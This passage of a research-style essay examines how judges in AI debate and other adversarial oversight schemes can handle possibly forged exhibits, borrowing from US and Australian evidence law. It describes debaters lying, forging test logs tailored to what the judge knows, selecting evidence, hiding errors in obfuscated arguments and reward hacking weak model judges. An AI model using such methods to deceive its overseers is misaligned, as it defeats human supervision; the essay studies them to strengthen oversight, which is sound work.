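# Provisionally trusting evidence in AI debate and other adversarial oversight schemes

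## How does AI debate work, and where does evidence enter it?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to train such systems to be honest. It is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep human supervision accurate when the AI is more capable than the people supervising it.

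Much of what a debater tells the judge is reasoning, which the judge can follow. But some of it is evidence from outside the debate, such as a quotation, a log, a test result or a recording. The debater may have made this evidence up, and the judge often cannot tell by looking at it. One possible response is to assume provisionally that the evidence is genuine, decide whether it matters, and check separately whether it is genuine. Courts have long experience with this problem, but debate researchers have less because several of their best-known experiments guaranteed that the evidence was genuine.

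### The game

Developers already train language models on human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This depends on people recognising good answers. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debates between human experts that OpenAI staged in 2019, compares the difficulty to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. Such pay encourages lazy and incorrect answers, and a model with superhuman knowledge of physics would face the same incentive.

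Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by sorting tasks according to how hard they are to supervise. Some tasks a person can demonstrate. Others, such as making an oddly built simulated robot do a backflip, are beyond a person's ability to perform, but a person can still see whether the robot did it. Harder again are questions where even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be flawed too, so the first system should have a chance to reply, and so on until the person has enough to decide. The simplest version of the resulting game has five steps:

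1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. The first debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The second, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had not thought of. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind. Each debater goes straight for the most damaging reply, so neither lists the beaches of Bali or the summer temperatures of Alaska. Irving and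 colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about the whole tree, and a novice can count the score at the end.

Debate in this form is mainly a training method. Copies of one model debate each other many times, and after training the model can give its answer and stop at step 2. The original proposal lets the debaters choose their own answers, and even agree. Many later experiments instead assign one right answer and one wrong one, so one debater always argues for a falsehood.

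### The central bet

Debate depends on the claim, made by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, a debater that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

A mathematical version of the claim shows what a refutation needs. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some huge number. Alice gives a total, along with totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after a modest number of rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. In general, a judge that can only run efficient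 (polynomial-time) computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without the debate, the same judge checking one proposed answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

That result allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for the honest debater. In its simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs to do little more work than solving the problem would take, even against a liar with unlimited resources. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a known gap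 in doubly-efficient debate. When the steps are too large for a person to judge and the debaters have to break them down further, a dishonest debater can offer a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that something is wrong but be unable to show the judge where.

Experiments often use two variations on this setup. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as this judge. In the second variation, the judge is also a model, usually weaker than the debaters, and stands in for a human supervisor whose time is expensive.

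In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters could read a story that the judge could not, and the judge had to answer a question about it. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested model judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it had a clear advantage over a judge answering alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On mathematics, logic and similar tasks, where debaters and judge had the same information, the advantage was small or absent. Much of the benefit of debate therefore seems to come from giving the judge evidence that the judge would otherwise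 lack. In both experiments, a tool verified the debaters' quotations.

Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debates about unfamiliar technologies raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Most model judges showed no comparable gain, and some got worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train models on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. A model trained without an opponent soon learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, and adding a critic largely prevented this. The critic needed a word limit because the judge favoured length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every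 time.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, come closest to separating the effect of persuasion from that of evidence. Their debaters argued over who was guilty in a detective story and were told not to invent facts. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, padding, fallacies or anchoring (leaning on whatever the reader met first). The choices of 369 human judges moved 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not it was right, so judges were misled without fabricated evidence. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one model judge in a trial, so the figure describes manipulation selected because it seemed likely to work.

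### Arguments and exhibits

In the prime-counting debate, the debaters narrow every dispute until it reaches something the judge can check. A debate could instead be about whether a software component is safe to deploy. One debater says it is, and shows the judge a log of a safety test, with a date, a version number, a list of checks and the result "passed". The other says it is unsafe. The judge did not run the test and has never seen the machine it ran on.

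The opponent can try narrowing the dispute as before, first to one section of the log and then to one line. This may expose a contradiction, such as a check that finishes before it starts. But if the forger was careful, the dispute ends at a single line of text, and the judge cannot determine by reasoning alone whether a test program or the debater wrote it.

An argument is something the judge can follow and test with what it already has. An exhibit is an item that a debater offers as coming from outside its own argument, and it points to something the judge has not seen, such as an event, a document, or a program run. The debater who offers the exhibit is the proponent, and the other debater is the opponent. Arguments and exhibits usually arrive together. For example, "The component passed, so it is safe" contains an inference that the judge can attack, since passing one test may not make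 a component safe, and a factual premise that depends on the test log.

Irving and colleagues recognised this problem. When a question involves more material than a judge could read, such as a very large image, they let debaters reveal small pieces of it. They add that debate works only if the revealed piece "cannot be a lie", since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Similarly, in the demonstration game in OpenAI's public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), anything the debaters say may be false, but the one pixel each may reveal is certain to be true. Barnes and colleagues avoided the problem through their choice of questions. They dropped one about the odd behaviour of slinky toys because videos settled the answer but no one could explain it, and they did not expect debate to work where a debater can say only "I have empirical evidence".

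In the later theory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead model outside information as coming from an *oracle*, a source that answers any query in one step. The oracle stands for human judgement, search results, camera or sensor readings and the output of other software. The judge can query it too, so if the debaters disagree about what a search returned, the judge runs the search. An exhibit, by contrast, is what a debater says was the response to a query it made earlier, perhaps last week. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues translate their model into a training procedure, the judge's queries become questions to human raters, who cannot go back and take last week's sensor reading themselves.

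The line between argument and exhibit also depends on whether the judge checks what it is told. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had weaker models judge answers to coding and logic problems. The judges saw the whole problem, so in principle they could check everything a critic said. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are few, and in those two the critics were also no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers. But a judge that accepts a checkable argument without checking it loses the advantage arguments have over exhibits.

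### How a judge can check an exhibit

The judge can check some exhibits immediately, such as a passage quoted from a document that the judge also has open.

Some checks need a tool. Software can match a quotation against a source text that the judge may not read, or confirm that a file carries a valid digital signature. Barnes and colleagues used a simple version of this in their debates, with numbered references to earlier statements that the judge could rely on to reproduce the original words. These tools are fast and easy to run, but they check only narrow points. A matching tool can confirm that the words occur in the source, but not whether the next sentence retracts them.

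Sometimes only a third party can confirm an exhibit, such as the laboratory that ran a test, the company that holds the original records, or the author of a letter. The same is often true of source citations. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instructs debaters to include a web address with every piece of highlighted evidence, and warns them that the judge may have limited access to evidence. A judge who cannot open the page learns from the address only where somebody else could look.

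Finally, some exhibits are impossible to check, such as a reading from a sensor that kept no record, or a file whose only copy the debater has always held.

The test log could fall under any of the last three headings. If the testing service signs its logs, a tool can check the signature. If the service only keeps copies, someone has to ask it. If the debater ran the test on a machine that no longer exists, the log is the only record of the test. The judge might have the test rerun, which could settle whether the component passes today but would not show that the log accurately records the earlier run. A *screener* is a person, model or tool that does such checking separately from the judge.

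### What there is to decide about an exhibit

"Can I trust this log?" runs together several questions that have different answers.

*Relevance* is an exhibit's tendency to raise or lower the probability of a fact that matters. For example, a log of a component's safety test is relevant to whether the component is safe, while a log showing that its documentation has no spelling mistakes has little or no relevance.

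*Genuineness*, or authenticity, means that an exhibit is what the debater presenting it says it is. A log is not genuine if the debater made it up, or if the debater took an unaltered log from an earlier version and presented it as the log of the current one.

*Reliability* is how far one can trust the process that produced a genuine exhibit to give correct results. For example, a test program with a bug that makes it report "passed" whatever happens is unreliable, even though its logs are genuine.

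*Weight* is how far the exhibit should move the judge, all things considered. A genuine log from a reliable test deserves little weight if the test covers one danger out of fifty. It also deserves less weight if the debater ran the test ten times and showed the judge the only pass. A debater can select evidence this way without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a debater required to report accurately, within a small tolerance, can keep a good chance of winning and still use its choice of reports to influence what else the judge learns.

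*Provisional trust* means treating an exhibit as genuine for one step of the reasoning while leaving that open for a later check. With the log, the judge supposes that it really is the record of a safety test on this component, and asks whether it would then make the component's safety more probable. If the proponent openly offers a log for an old release that shares no code with the present one, it would not, and the judge can put the log aside without finding out who wrote it. If the log would make safety more probable, the judge knows that it matters but has learned nothing about whether it is real.

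## How do courts decide whether an exhibit may be treated as genuine?

Courts already practise something close to provisional trust. When a party offers a document, the trial judge asks whether it would matter if it were real, makes a limited check that it could be real, and leaves the fact-finder to decide whether it is real. In a jury trial, the judge decides which exhibits the jury may see (their admissibility), and the jury then decides the facts. US federal courts follow the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). An amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered in April changes only Rule 801, on hearsay, and takes effect on December 1, 2026.

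### A test log before a jury

Suppose a component fails and injures someone, who sues the manufacturer. The manufacturer offers the jury a safety test log with the result "passed". The injured person's lawyer objects that somebody wrote the log after the accident.

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to change the probability of a fact that matters to the case. The log meets this test because the trial judge provisionally trusts it, and a pass would make a defect at least slightly less probable. Rule 402 then makes the log admissible unless some other rule excludes it.

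Rule 901(a), which governs genuineness, requires the manufacturer to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the log is what the manufacturer claims it is. The engineer who ran the test could testify to that, or the manufacturer could point to the log's distinctive contents and the circumstances in which it was found. The trial judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the log genuine, which is called the sufficiency standard. Rule 104(b) applies the same standard to all evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact. The committee that drafted the rules regarded authentication as an instance of this, calling it "a special aspect of relevancy" in a note quoted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 901 Commentary*.

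The trial judge alone decides other conditions of admission, under Rule 104(a). If an engineer typed the test result in by hand, the log is also hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but they make an exception for records that a business keeps as a regular practice. To use the exception, the manufacturer must persuade the judge that the log more likely than not qualifies, which is the preponderance standard.

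Finally, Rule 403 lets the trial judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or wasting time "substantially" outweigh its probative value, or how much it can help prove a fact.

If the log passes all of this, the jury sees it, and the two sides can argue again about whether it was forged. Rule 104(e) preserves each side's right to give the jury evidence about how much weight an exhibit deserves. The jury may conclude that the log is fake, or that it is genuine and the test was useless.

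### How low the lower threshold is

The leading case on the sufficiency standard is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). Prosecutors had charged Guy Huddleston with possessing and selling stolen videocassettes. Nobody disputed that he sold the tapes or that they were stolen, so the main issue was whether he knew they were stolen. A shop owner testified that two months earlier Huddleston had offered him new televisions at $28 each and said he could get several thousand. On the prosecution's theory, this testimony was relevant only if the televisions were stolen too, because repeated deals in stolen goods from the same suspicious supplier would suggest that Huddleston knew about the tapes.

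Huddleston argued that the trial judge should first have found it more likely than not that the televisions were stolen. The court unanimously disagreed. Under Rule 104(b), the trial judge considers all the evidence and asks whether a reasonable jury could find the fact more likely than not, without weighing credibility or making a finding. Here the low price, the large quantity, the missing bill of sale and Huddleston's other dealings with the same supplier were together enough for a jury to reasonably find that the televisions were stolen.

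A trial judge might therefore think a log has a 30% chance of being genuine and still have to accept that the manufacturer has met the requirement, because reasonable jurors could put the chance above 50%. Huddleston's appeal concerned televisions rather than a forged document, but Rule 901(a) has the same wording, and Johnson (2025) reads it the same way in *What Authentication Requires*. US rulemakers have drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fabrications, but it is not in force.

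The lower threshold is stricter in one respect, because it must be met with evidence the jury can hear. A trial judge deciding a question under Rule 104(a) may rely on material that the jury will never hear. Saltzburg (2015), in *Authentication and Hearsay*, imagines a prosecution over a website, in which a police officer tells the judge that three of the defendant's friends heard the defendant claim the site. The judge may believe the officer and find, for the purposes of the hearsay rule, that the statements on the site are the defendant's. But the officer's report is itself inadmissible hearsay, so if the prosecution has nothing else, the jury would have no evidence connecting the defendant to the site, and the prosecution has failed to authenticate it. Saltzburg concludes that an exhibit containing hearsay must meet both standards, each judged on the evidence allowed for it.

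The decision also depends on what the proponent must show, and Johnson finds courts divided on this, mostly without noticing. In a California murder trial, police had found photographs of handguns on the defendant's phone. The defence objected that the prosecution had not shown that the guns were real, let alone that one of them was the murder weapon. The appeal court held that the prosecution had authenticated the pictures as "gun photos found on defendant's phone", which was all it had claimed. Johnson calls this the descriptive reading of Rule 901(a). Most courts apply a prescriptive reading, under which the proponent must support every fact on which the exhibit's relevance depends. For the gun photographs, that would mean at least showing that they accurately depict what they seem to depict.

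On the descriptive reading, which Johnson prefers, the manufacturer could claim only that the log is a file from its test server, and a technician who copied the file could confirm this. Johnson would make reliability a separate condition of admission. Without such a condition, the descriptive reading would be risky in AI debate. Training rewards a debater for winning, so it could learn to claim very little about its exhibits and leave the judge to assume the rest.

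### Why the jury gets the question

The preponderance standard for Rule 104(a) comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). An informant recorded Angelo Lonardo saying on the phone that a "gentleman friend" had questions about a cocaine deal. Bourjaily later arrived at the agreed parking lot, and agents found the cocaine and more than $20,000 in his car. Prosecutors could use Lonardo's words against Bourjaily only if the two men were in a conspiracy. The court held that the trial judge had to find this more likely than not, to ensure that the policies behind the evidence rules were properly considered before the jury heard the evidence. In a footnote, the court left open the standard for Rule 104(b), which it settled a year later in Huddleston's case.

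The drafters explained the different treatment in a committee note, which appears beneath the rule in the U.S. Code's *Rule 104*. Their example is a letter that appears to come from Y and contains an admission. If Y neither wrote nor authorised the letter, it proves nothing against Y. If trial judges alone decided such questions, the drafters wrote, the jury's role would be "greatly restricted and in some cases virtually destroyed". A judge who ruled the letter a forgery would often be deciding the whole case. The drafters distinguish this from ordinary relevance, such as whether it matters that a murder suspect bought the right kind of weapon the day before the killing. Legal scholars have attacked that distinction, and a 2026 proposal would rewrite Rule 104.

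A second reason concerns how jurors think. Hearsay can persuade jurors even where the law has good grounds for excluding it, so they cannot be relied on to screen it out themselves. A forgery is supposed to be different because a juror who decides that Y never wrote the letter has no further use for it. In the explanatory note to the state's Rule 104, North Dakota Courts assume that jurors will recognise that the evidence has lost its force and will be able to ignore it once instructed.

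These reasons don't apply equally to AI debate. Protecting the jury's role is a choice about who should hold power in a trial, and a debate judge has no comparable claim to protection. The second reason would apply to any judge, human or model, but it is a prediction about behaviour for which the drafters offered no evidence. A federal appeals court has also doubted it. In *United States v. James* (1979), the Fifth Circuit took the statements of alleged conspirators away from the jury because they could "color other evidence even in the mind of a conscientious juror". A vivid forgery might likewise affect how a debate judge sees the other evidence.

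### Proof that comes later, or never

Lawyers cannot always present evidence in a convenient order. The manufacturer's first witness may need to discuss the log on Monday, while the engineer who ran the test cannot testify until Thursday. Rule 104(b) allows the trial judge to admit the log on the condition that the missing fact is proved later. Lawyers call this "connecting it up".

If the engineer never appears, and nothing else would let a jury find the log genuine, the trial judge must tell the jury to disregard it. But according to a standard treatise by Wright and Graham, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Huddleston*, the judge has no duty to make sure that the promised proof arrived, and the objecting party must ask for the exhibit's removal at the close of the trial. If that party forgets, the exhibit stays in evidence without the promised proof.

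An instruction to disregard the log also comes after the jurors have read it. To address this problem, the Fifth Circuit held in *James* that the prosecution should, whenever reasonably practicable, prove the connecting facts before the jury hears the disputed statement. Otherwise the trial judge may admit the statement subject to later proof. If that proof fails, the judge must decide whether an instruction can repair the damage or the case needs a mistrial, which means starting again before a new jury. The court wanted to avoid mistrials partly because they waste so much time.

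*James* concerned hearsay rather than forged exhibits, and *Bourjaily* later rejected the *James* rule that the trial judge must ignore the disputed statement when looking for a conspiracy. But the same danger arises whenever a judge sees an exhibit before anyone has supported it. Starting over may be easier with a model judge, though. A new trial needs new jurors and recalled witnesses, while a model judge could start again from an edited transcript. The edit would have to remove the exhibit and every later argument that relied on it.

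### Using an exhibit to prove its own genuineness

A proponent often points to the exhibit itself as evidence that it is genuine. Saltzburg recounts a 1997 appeal, *United States v. Harvey*, that shows when this works. Officers had found marijuana plots near a remote campsite in an Illinois forest. A satchel beside Roderick Harvey's bed in one of the tents contained notebooks with planting dates and to-do lists. The prosecution offered no handwriting evidence, but argued that only the person who planted the marijuana would keep such notes, so Harvey must have written them.

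The appeals court called this "circular reasoning at its worst", because the prosecution still had to prove that Harvey had planted the marijuana. It nevertheless accepted the notebooks because they lay next to his bed, in a place where officers had seen nobody else, and repeatedly mentioned a dog named Drigo. Harvey had asked the arresting officers about his dog, and one of them remembered the name as "Drago".

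The notebooks' contents helped because they matched something the officers had learned independently, and because the officers had found the notebooks themselves. *Bourjaily* involved a similar match. The court allowed the trial judge to consider Lonardo's statements in deciding whether there was a conspiracy, and noted that the "friend" had then appeared when and where Lonardo had said he would.

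An AI debater's test log may lack both supports. If the debater produced the file, nobody else found it. A debater that knows what the judge knows can also write a log to match, with the correct version number and a plausible date. Agreement between the log and the judge's information is then weak evidence of where the log came from. It would be stronger evidence if the log agreed with a fact the debater could not have known when it submitted the file.

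### Provisional relevance in Australia

Under section 55(1) of Australia's Commonwealth Evidence Act 1995, evidence is relevant if it could, "if it were accepted", rationally affect the assessment of how probable a disputed fact is. Several states and territories have close counterparts to the Act, and the High Court of Australia's *IMM v The Queen* (2016) quotes the section from the Northern Territory's version.

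Section 57, headed "Provisional relevance", covers evidence whose relevance depends on a further finding, including a finding that the evidence is what the party claims. The court may treat such evidence as relevant if that finding is reasonably open, or on the condition that later evidence will make it so. This is very close to Rule 104(b). The assumption in section 55 therefore does not by itself get a forged exhibit admitted, because where relevance depends on genuineness, there must be some basis for finding the exhibit genuine. Section 58 adds that the court may examine a document and draw reasonable inferences from it, including about its authenticity.

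Two trial judges have disagreed about whether genuineness is still a separate requirement for admitting a document. In *National Australia Bank v Rusu* (1999), Justice Bryson of the New South Wales Supreme Court required a party relying on business documents to use outside evidence to prove what they were. In *ACCC v Air New Zealand (No 1)* (2012), a price-fixing case, Justice Perram of the Federal Court rejected that approach. He reasoned that the Evidence Act requires documents to be relevant but has no rule admitting only authentic ones, and that section 58 allows the court to infer from a document's own form and contents that it is genuine. If the parties still dispute the point, the fact-finder settles it with the rest of the evidence.

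Justice Perram's view suits litigation in which companies hand over thousands of ordinary business records, since calling a witness for each would be slow and few are likely to be forged. His view depends on convincing documents being hard to fake, or at least on people having little reason to fake them. Neither condition holds for a debater that can generate a convincing log in seconds and gains from doing so. Justice Bryson's insistence on outside proof suits such exhibits better.

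### How long the assumption lasts

If a court tests relevance by assuming that the evidence will be accepted, it must drop that assumption at some point. In *IMM*, an appeal by a man whom a jury had convicted of sexual offences against a child, the justices of the High Court of Australia disagreed about when. Besides relevance, the trial judge had to assess the "probative value" of some of the evidence. The Act defines probative value as the extent to which evidence could rationally affect the probability of a disputed fact, without adding the words "if it were accepted". Section 137, one of the rules that depend on probative value, requires the trial judge to exclude prosecution evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice to the defendant outweighs that value.

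Four of the seven justices held that the assumption continues. The definition shares its central phrase with section 55, so they gave the phrase the same meaning in both places. They also reasoned that a trial judge usually rules on evidence when a party offers it, before cross-examination and before the rest of the case is known, and so cannot yet tell how much to believe. Credibility and reliability are generally matters for the jury, and the justices used "reliability" broadly, to cover how far the jury could trust a witness's account. They allowed that evidence could be so "inherently incredible, fanciful or preposterous" that no rational jury would accept it, in which case it would not even be relevant.

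Evidence could still be inadmissible even on the assumption that the jury would accept it. The child had described another occasion on which the man ran his hand up her leg, and the majority held that the trial judge should have excluded this evidence. Even if accepted, one part of a witness's account adds little support to another part from the same witness. All seven justices allowed the appeal.

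The other three justices rejected the assumption for probative value. Justice Gageler thought the missing words had been left out on purpose, because the law reform proposals behind the Act included reliability in probative value but not in relevance. He added that the practical difference was small. On his approach, the trial judge would ask only whether a jury *could* rationally find the evidence reliable and, if so, would give the evidence its full potential value.

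The justices applied their views to the example of a witness who identifies a stranger glimpsed briefly in fog. Justice Gageler would give the identification high probative value unless no rational jury could rely on it, in which case it would have none. The majority said it was weak even when taken at its highest. That is hard to reconcile with their own rule, since the fog matters only as a reason to doubt the identification. Hamer, in *The Unstable Province of Jury Fact-Finding*, calls the majority judgment self-contradictory.

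*IMM* was about believing a witness and did not decide anything about forged documents, but a debate judge that provisionally trusts a log also has to choose when to stop assuming it is genuine. US law gives a different answer from *IMM* for facts on which relevance depends. In a footnote in *Huddleston*, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a trial judge balancing probative value against prejudice under Rule 403 may consider how strong the proof of the disputed fact is, so doubts that were not enough to exclude the evidence under Rule 104(b) can still count at that later step. This is the safer model for debate, because a debate judge that still assumes the log is genuine when deciding how far to rely on it will give a possible forgery the weight of a real record.

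### One person screens and another decides

Saltzburg calls the trial judge a "fact screener" when the question is genuineness and a fact-finder when it is hearsay. A screener removes only the exhibits that no reasonable jury could find genuine and passes the rest to the jury without endorsing them.

Separating the judge's role from the jury's also limits what the jury sees. Rule 103(d) requires the trial judge, as far as practicable, to keep inadmissible evidence from reaching the jury by any means, and Rule 104(c) provides for hearings out of the jury's earshot where justice requires. The judge can therefore examine a suspicious log and reject it without the jury learning that it exists. In a trial without a jury, the judge who excludes the log has already read it and must still decide the case.

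An AI debate with a single judge resembles a trial without a jury. An exhibit, such as a log, appears in the transcript as soon as a debater offers it, so the judge sees it together with the argument built on it. Copying the arrangement in jury trials would require a separate screener that examines each exhibit first and shows the judge only those it admits.

The screener's standard would then have to suit what the judge does next. Courts can use a low threshold because the opponent can later call witnesses, cross-examine the engineer and tell the jury that the log is a fake. If a debate judge instead treated the screener's pass as a finding that the log is genuine, a forger would only have to meet the sufficiency standard.

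## Can relevance be judged apart from genuineness?

A judge using provisional trust first asks whether a test log would matter if it were genuine, and only later whether it is. US evidence law only partly supports separating these questions. Its drafters treated authentication as an aspect of relevance because they thought a forged exhibit has no bearing on a case. On that view, a court must consider genuineness before it can finish deciding relevance. Legal scholars have argued since 1980 that this view rests on a mistake about probability. In 2026 the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence agreed with them and proposed rewriting Rule 104(b).

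### The orthodox view

The drafters took the label "conditional relevancy" from *Basic Problems of Evidence* (1962) by the evidence scholar Edmund Morgan, which they cited in their 1972 note. Berman's *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* reproduces the note. One of the drafters' examples is a spoken warning that a party uses to prove that X knew of a danger. If X did not hear the warning, it proves nothing about what X knew.

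Ordinary relevance is a connection between two facts, the evidence and what it helps to prove. Conditional relevance, as Johnson describes it, adds a third fact, called the predicate fact, on which the connection depends. In the warning example, the predicate fact is that X heard the warning. For a letter or a test log, it is usually that the exhibit is genuine.

Rule 104(b) therefore sets a sufficiency standard, under which a jury must be able to find that the fact on which relevance depends is more likely true than not. A log invented after an accident is no record of whether the component passed its test, so the reasoning seems right that evidence is irrelevant if fake. Its weak point is the step from there to "irrelevant unless probably genuine".

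### A possibility is enough

Vaughn Ball criticized that step in *The Myth of Conditional Relevancy* (1980). As Johnson retells the argument, Ball objected that the rule requires jurors to regard the predicate as either true or false. Jurors seldom know enough to do that, but they can roughly estimate how likely it is, and Rule 401 requires only that evidence make a fact more or less probable.

In Johnson's example, the prosecution wants to show that a defendant had the murder weapon, and there is a 40% chance that a certain pistol was the weapon. If new evidence raises the chance that the defendant had that pistol from 80% to 90%, the chance that the defendant had the murder weapon rises from 32% to 36%. The evidence helps even though the predicate, that this pistol was the weapon, is less likely than not. The gain would be smaller if the pistol were less likely to be the weapon, but it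 would disappear only if that chance were zero, for example because the bullets could not have come from that kind of pistol.

A defender of Rule 104(b) could reply that the rule is also about probabilities, since it requires that jurors could find the predicate more than 50% likely. Johnson answers that 50% is not a threshold for relevance. A warning is better evidence if X had a 60% chance of hearing it than if the chance was 40%, but it has some value either way. The chance of hearing changes the warning's probative value, which comes in degrees, while relevance is all or nothing.

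In AI debate, a judge who rejected only irrelevant exhibits would admit nearly every forgery whose contents bear on the question, because almost any exhibit might be genuine. A relevance test removes exhibits that would not matter even if they were real, but it offers almost no protection against forgery. A threshold that does protect against forgery needs a justification other than relevance.

The warning example also leaves out the possibility that a forgery is itself evidence. If X did not hear the warning, the jury learns nothing about what X knew. But a debater with a safe component has less need to forge a log, so a forged log can count against the component. A log of doubtful origin could therefore count for or against the component, depending on how likely forgery is if the component is safe and how likely it is if the component is unsafe.

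### Every exhibit has conditions

Ronald Allen reused Ball's title in 1992 to make a broader objection. Allen argued that evidence always supports a conclusion through some further premise, so "no distinction can be drawn between relevancy and conditional relevancy". The drafters' example of *ordinary* relevance was the murder suspect's purchase of a weapon, but even that matters only if, among other things, the suspect still had the weapon on the day of the killing.

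Allen put the case to the federal rules committee in May 2026, in remarks recorded by its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). One of Allen's examples was a prison fight in which the two sides disputed who attacked first. The prisoner wanted to show that the guards were putting on leather gloves as they came to the cell. In a town where the prison is the main employer, everyone knows that guards who put on gloves intend to fight, so the jury would see at once that the gloves support self-defence. Jurors in New York or Chicago would need someone to explain the custom. The evidence depends on the same premise in both places, which differ only in whether the jurors already know it.

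The two facts also depend on each other for their relevance. If the warning matters only when X heard it, then whether X heard a warning matters only when someone gave one. The committee adopted this point in its explanatory note and concluded that both facts are then conditionally relevant.

One committee member replied that she had seen no problem with the rule in all her time as a litigator and judge, and that people understand that A can be relevant only if B is also proven. Her reply doesn't answer Allen's logic, but it suggests the distinction has some practical use. When a debate judge draws an inference from the test log, it assumes at least that tests of this kind find defects and that the debater didn't write the log itself. Allen is right that both premises are links in one chain. But the judge may know the first from general experience, which is little help with the second. Because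 a party with a stake in the result could have faked the log, the judge has good reason to check the second premise separately, even though that premise has no special connection to relevance.

### Other grounds for a threshold

Dale Nance, in *Conditional Relevance Reinterpreted* (1990), accepted that evidence stays relevant as long as the fact it depends on might be true. Nance proposed reading the conditional relevance rule as a demand for better evidence when it is available. On this reading, a court that excludes an unsupported log is pressing the manufacturer to call the engineer who ran the test.

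Johnson borrows an example from Nance to show that evidence can be relevant without being supported. A witness in a murder trial swears she knows that the defendant is the killer but does not say how she knows. Unless the jury is certain that she is inventing it or repeating worthless hearsay, her statement is relevant. Trial judges would still exclude it, because Rule 602 separately requires evidence that a witness has personal knowledge.

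In debate, Nance's approach would make the threshold depend on what the debater could have supplied. A debater that had access to a signed log would have no excuse for submitting an unsigned copy. The approach gives less guidance about a reading from a sensor that kept no record, since excluding the reading cannot produce better evidence in that debate. Excluding such readings might still help over the course of training, if debaters learned to collect evidence that others can check.

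Richard Friedman, in *Conditional Probative Value* (1994), kept the idea that evidence can depend on a predicate but made it a matter of degree. A court would compare how much the evidence proves with and without assuming that the predicate is true. He thought the sufficiency standard was too strict if the only aim was to evaluate the evidence rationally.

Of these proposals, Friedman's is the closest to provisional trust, because in the first half of the comparison the judge supposes that the log is genuine. A debate judge could also use the comparison to decide when to have a log checked. The judge should have it checked if it would settle the debate when genuine but proves little while its origin is in doubt, and needn't if it proves little either way.

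David Schwartz came closest to defending the threshold as it stands. In *A Foundation Theory of Evidence* (2011), Schwartz argued that Rule 104(b) is about whether a party has enough evidence to prove its case, and that both the rule's drafters and its critics were wrong to see it as a rule about relevance. Johnson breaks the argument into five steps:

1. Before a jury may consider a claim, the party making it must offer enough evidence for the jury to find each element more likely than not.
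2. The party must do this by proving one specific and detailed story. A general assertion of "negligence" or "causation" is not enough.
3. Every detail must meet the same standard, because a story whose details are joined by "and" cannot be more probable than its least probable detail.
4. A piece of evidence cannot help to prove a detail unless the evidence itself, and any fact its relevance depends on, are probably true. For example, a life insurance policy helps to show a motive for murder only if the defendant probably knew about it.
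5. A story may have gaps, but the party may not fill them with evidence of what merely *might* have happened, because that invites speculation.

If this is right, a log that is probably fake cannot support any part of a debater's case, and the 50% line is principled after all.

### The disjunction problem

Schwartz's third and fourth steps treat proof as a series of facts joined by "and". Johnson objects that parties often prove facts joined by "or", and that such a disjunction can be more probable than any of its parts.

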